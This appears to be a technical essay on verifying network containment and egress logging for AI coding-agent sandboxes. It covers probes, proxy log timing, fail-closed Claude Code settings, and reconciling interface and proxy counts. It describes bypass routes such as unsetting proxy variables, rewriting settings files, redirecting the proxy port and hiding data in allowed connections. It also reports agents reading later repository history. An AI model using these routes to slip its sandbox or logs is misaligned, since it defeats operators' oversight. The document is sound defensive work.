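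Liu and colleagues use a narrower test. When a sandbox starts, it tries to connect to three cloud metadata addresses, and the run fails if any of them answers. The network restricts each sandbox to a tunnel to the training system and a package proxy. Proxy variables provide "connectivity, not containment" because the model can see and unset them, so Liu and colleagues don't rely on them to enforce this restriction.

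This catches a dangerous kind of misconfiguration, but it doesn't test access to the rest of the Internet. A policy that blocked only those three addresses would pass. A sandbox with no policy would also pass on a machine without a metadata service, because nothing would answer. A better target is a server that the operator runs and has just contacted from outside the boundary. If the sandbox can't reach that server, the boundary is probably the reason.

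Liu and colleagues learned to check that a set-up step worked, not just that it ran. Their set-up process deletes a repository's history so that agents can't find the fix there. Any of the deletion commands can fail without stopping the run, so the team checks afterwards that no branches or links to remote copies are left. Through this check, they found that an earlier training run had gone 240 steps without the deletion control. In a run without that control, the share of attempts that looked at later history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The equivalent check for a firewall is to try a forbidden connection, even if the command that loads the rules reported success.

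### Testing the log as well as the connection

A probe that only tests whether a connection succeeds can't detect a proxy that has stopped logging. To test premise 3, the operator also has to look for the probe's entry in the log. The entry is easy to find if the probe requests a random hostname under a domain the operator owns. If the proxy decrypts traffic, the probe can use a random URL path instead, because the proxy can log it.

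Attempts A to G can serve as a probe suite if the operator controls the servers they contact, but the correct results depend on the design. D, the script that opens its own TLS connection, should fail behind an enforced explicit proxy and succeed under redirection with a default drop. It is therefore an adversarial probe in the explicit design and an enablement probe in the transparent one. A suite written for one design would report a fault in the other even if both worked correctly.

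Probes have to run in the same environment as the agent's commands. Anthropic suggests testing Claude Code's sandbox by asking the agent to run a few commands. The user can't type them at Claude Code's own shell prompt, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox. The user should also decline any offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, since a successful retry doesn't test the boundary.

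Start-up probes test the boundary only once. Running them again after the agent finishes would catch a rule that had disappeared, but not one that a program had removed and then restored. As with Anderson's tiger teams, failed attempts to escape don't prove that escape is impossible, so the operator still needs the argument from the four premises.

An operator may also want to test a new allowlist before enforcing it. The proxy used by Zarov and colleagues has an audit mode, which logs the requests that a policy would deny but lets them through. This reveals missing permissions without breaking a run. Each log line should include the mode, because an investigator could otherwise mistake a request that the proxy let through for one that it blocked.

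### How the restrictions affected agents

Davidovich and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a model with an agent program on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran each task three times under each of three policies. The first policy gave the agent administrator rights and an open network. The second removed only the administrator rights. The third and strictest also added the network allowlist, made the system directories read-only and tightened the limits on privileges.

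The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. For the other 82, Davidovich and colleagues showed that a permitted solution existed. The results for those tasks, as percentages of runs, were:

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

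Success fell by 7.4 percentage points, 5.6 of them before any network restriction applied. The other 1.8 came from the network, file and privilege limits together, so the study can't isolate the allowlist's effect. The agents rarely gave up, and most of the extra failures were runs that timed out.

Under the strictest policy, success rates across all 89 tasks fell by between 7.1 points, for Grok 4.5, and 18.3 points, for Claude Sonnet 5. Cost rose by 16.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 167.3% for Grok 4.5, which kept its success rate up by spending more. Davidovich and colleagues don't treat these figures as a ranking, because they ran each task only three times under each policy.

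The benchmark's own solutions used 21 domains that weren't on the allowlist, but the allowlist alone made only one task impossible. For the other tasks, a solver could get an equivalent file from a permitted host, for example by installing R packages from a different repository. A general list of developer sites may therefore be less restrictive than it looks, but agents have to spend time finding alternatives.

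Davidovich and colleagues also counted the actions the policy blocked, using the proxy's refusals, firewall counters, administrator-command logs and error messages in the agents' transcripts. They excluded runs with truncated transcripts because, even if the surviving text records no blocks, the missing text might have. For the same reason, an incomplete proxy log can't establish that nothing was blocked.

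Of the 2,051 strictest-policy runs with complete evidence, 500 had at least one network refusal, and those 500 averaged 10.5 refusals each. By a rough matching method, 62% of all network refusals were repeat attempts to reach a destination the policy had already blocked. Package installers retry automatically, so these repeats are not evidence that the model itself kept trying. Operators reviewing refusals should count distinct hosts as well as log lines.

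The task that the allowlist made impossible asked for the number of tokens in an online dataset, but agents still passed it in 13 runs by submitting the expected number. Davidovich and colleagues describe one run in which the proxy refused the download and the agent never obtained the data. The model may have memorized the answer, though the transcript can't prove it. With an open network, it would have been harder to rule out a download by some other route.

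The study measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not how secure the restrictions were. Its probes provide some evidence that the boundary was in place at the start of each run, but the success rates don't show whether anything got past it later.

### When the sandbox can't start

A start-up check is useful only if a failure stops the run. Anthropic says that if Claude Code's sandbox can't start because a package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. This keeps the tool usable, but the commands then have direct network access, so an operator's proxy log may be empty even though the agent used the network.

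Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit instead. For organizations that require the sandbox, Anthropic describes a centrally managed configuration with three settings:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last setting turns off retries outside the sandbox. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so this configuration prevents it from starting there. The organization can move Windows users to a Linux environment on the same machine.

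Checking for missing packages doesn't detect a fault in the sandbox's own code. According to a 2025 security advisory, CVE-2025-66479, versions of Anthropic's sandbox runtime before 0.0.16 didn't properly enforce network restrictions if the policy listed no allowed domains. An operator who wanted to block every host could therefore have left the network open. The software was installed and its policy was valid, so only a test of the network itself, which could have been a single direct probe, would have exposed the fault.

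### When the proxy writes its log line

Even a proxy that receives every connection can lose records, depending on when it writes them. Squid normally writes an access-log line after a request finishes, which for a CONNECT tunnel is when the tunnel closes. Envoy, the open-source proxy that Istio uses for its sidecars, also writes at the end by default, but an operator can configure it to write when a connection opens and at regular intervals afterwards.

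Suppose a program opens a tunnel at 10:00 and uploads data until the proxy crashes at 12:47. The surviving record depends on the proxy's settings:

| When the proxy writes | What the log contains after the crash |
|---|---|
| At the end only | Nothing about this tunnel |
| At the start and the end | The host and the opening time |
| At the start, every ten minutes, and at the end | The host, the opening time, and the amount of data sent up to 12:40 |

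With the first setting, a connection that lasted almost three hours leaves no log entry, and premise 3 fails even though the proxy worked normally until the crash. This setting can also mislead someone who reads the log during a run, because open tunnels have no entries yet.

A safer proxy makes a record before it lets anything out:

1. It receives the CONNECT request and checks the policy.
2. It writes a start record with the host, its decision and an identifier for the connection, and waits until the storage system confirms the write.
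3. If it has allowed the request, it looks up the hostname and opens the outbound connection.
4. When the connection closes, it writes an end record with the same identifier and the amount of data in each direction.

The start record has to come before the hostname lookup because the lookup itself can send data outside the boundary. After a crash, a start record with no matching end record shows that the program may have contacted the host, but not how much it sent.

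Waiting for storage slows down each new connection. The operating system may report a line as written while it is still in memory, where it would survive a crash of the proxy but not a power failure. Forcing every line to disk takes longer, though a busy proxy can write several start records at once and then release those connections together. Sending the records to another machine also protects them if the proxy's disk fails, as long as the proxy waits for that machine to confirm them.

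If the proxy can't write the start record, it has to refuse the connection. By default, Squid stops the affected worker process if it can't write to the log, unless the operator has configured it to discard the records instead. But Squid writes a tunnel's log line when the tunnel ends, so the data has already left by the time Squid detects the error. Stopping the worker limits further losses but doesn't recover the missing line.

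If the proxy refuses traffic whenever it can't write to its log, a full disk can stop every agent that uses it. An operator can reduce that risk with a separate disk for the log, an alert well before that disk fills, and a second proxy that writes its log somewhere else.

Snowflake uses a pool of proxies for the sandboxes in which its customers run their own code. If a proxy fails, its open connections reset and the clients reconnect through a healthy one (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026, *SNAS*). The failure appears as an ordinary retry, and traffic doesn't bypass the policy, so premise 2 stays true during a crash. As with Squid, whether the log also records the broken connections depends on when the failed proxy wrote its lines.

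### Protecting the rules and the log

Premise 4 requires the rules, the proxy and the log to be out of the sandbox's reach. In the experiments by Davidovich and colleagues, the proxy runs on the same virtual machine as the agent, but under the administrator account, and the agent's account can't gain administrator rights. They also blocked the agent's access to the cloud provider's control ports, which could have given it another way to gain privileges. This arrangement wouldn't work under their open policy, where the agent is an administrator and could stop the proxy or edit the log.

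Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker might take over the whole machine that hosts a sandbox. Snowflake therefore enforces each policy twice:

1. A central service compiles a policy for the job and signs it with a key that the host machine doesn't have.
2. The host checks every packet from the sandbox against the policy, and logs and blocks violations.
3. The host sends approved packets through a tunnel to a proxy, with a label that identifies the policy.
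4. The proxy, which has already verified the policy's signature, checks the packets again before sending them to the Internet.

An attacker who controlled the host could disable the check in step 2 and delete its record of violations. But the proxy would still block forbidden destinations, and the attacker couldn't add a destination to the policy without invalidating its signature. The proxy is therefore the better place to keep a complete main log, because all outbound traffic has to pass through it.

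On a developer's own machine, the agent's configuration files also need protection. Claude Code's sandbox normally prevents commands from editing its settings, but a user can turn off the file restrictions and keep only the network ones. Anthropic warns that a command could then rewrite a settings file and give itself wider access on its next run. Without this warning, an operator who uses the sandbox only for its network log might see no reason to keep the file restrictions.

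A settings file can also redirect traffic away from the operator's log. Claude Code lets users replace its built-in proxy by setting a port, and a repository's settings file can do the same unless certain restrictions are in force. Sandboxed commands would then use that port, and their requests might bypass the operator's logging proxy. The managed configuration above stops repositories from setting the port, but users can still set it in their own settings. With `allowManagedDomainsOnly` on, only the administrator can set it.

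### Reconciling two sets of counts

After a run, an operator can compare the proxy's totals with an independent count. A Linux host can count the connections and bytes that arrive from the sandbox's network interface. Programs in the sandbox can't change this count because the host keeps it on its own side of the interface.

Each TCP connection that a program tries to open should appear in either the proxy log or the drop log:

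```
surplus = interface count − proxy log count − drop log count
```

Suppose the operator finds these totals, after removing packet headers and retransmissions from the interface's byte count:

| Source | TCP connections | Data sent by the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox's interface | 420 | 61.8 MB |
| Proxy log | 409 | 21.6 MB |
| Drop log | 8 | 0 MB |
| Surplus | 3 | 40.2 MB |

Three connections, which carried almost two-thirds of the data, are missing from both logs. The destination addresses in the host's records can help explain why. If the connections went to the proxy's port, the boundary held, but the proxy lost their log lines or hadn't yet written them, so premise 3 is in doubt. If they went anywhere else, the traffic took another route and premise 2 has failed.

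The operator has to match connections individually, not just compare totals. A client can send several requests over one connection to the proxy, and some proxies write a line for each request, so the extra lines could hide a missing connection in the totals. Matching by the client's port number and the time avoids this, if the proxy logs both. The log also has to include the amount of data the client sent, but Squid's default format gives only the size of the reply.

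Byte counts rarely agree exactly. An operator who tolerated a 2% difference in this example would ignore up to 1.2 MB, enough for thousands of access keys. Byte counts are therefore better at revealing large transfers, but comparing connection counts can reveal a small transfer that falls within the tolerance. UDP traffic needs a separate comparison, with the firewall set to log UDP packets before dropping them.

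The comparison works only if every relevant flow reaches the counter, so the operator has to count flows on every interface the sandbox has. An empty network namespace has no outside interface, so the operator would have to compare the relay's connections with the proxy's. A connection to a different service through a Unix socket would not appear in either count.

Data hidden in a permitted connection appears in both counts, so it leaves no surplus. The operator can look for it by comparing uploads with what each host normally receives. For example, a package registry that mostly sends files to the sandbox shouldn't receive 40 MB from it.
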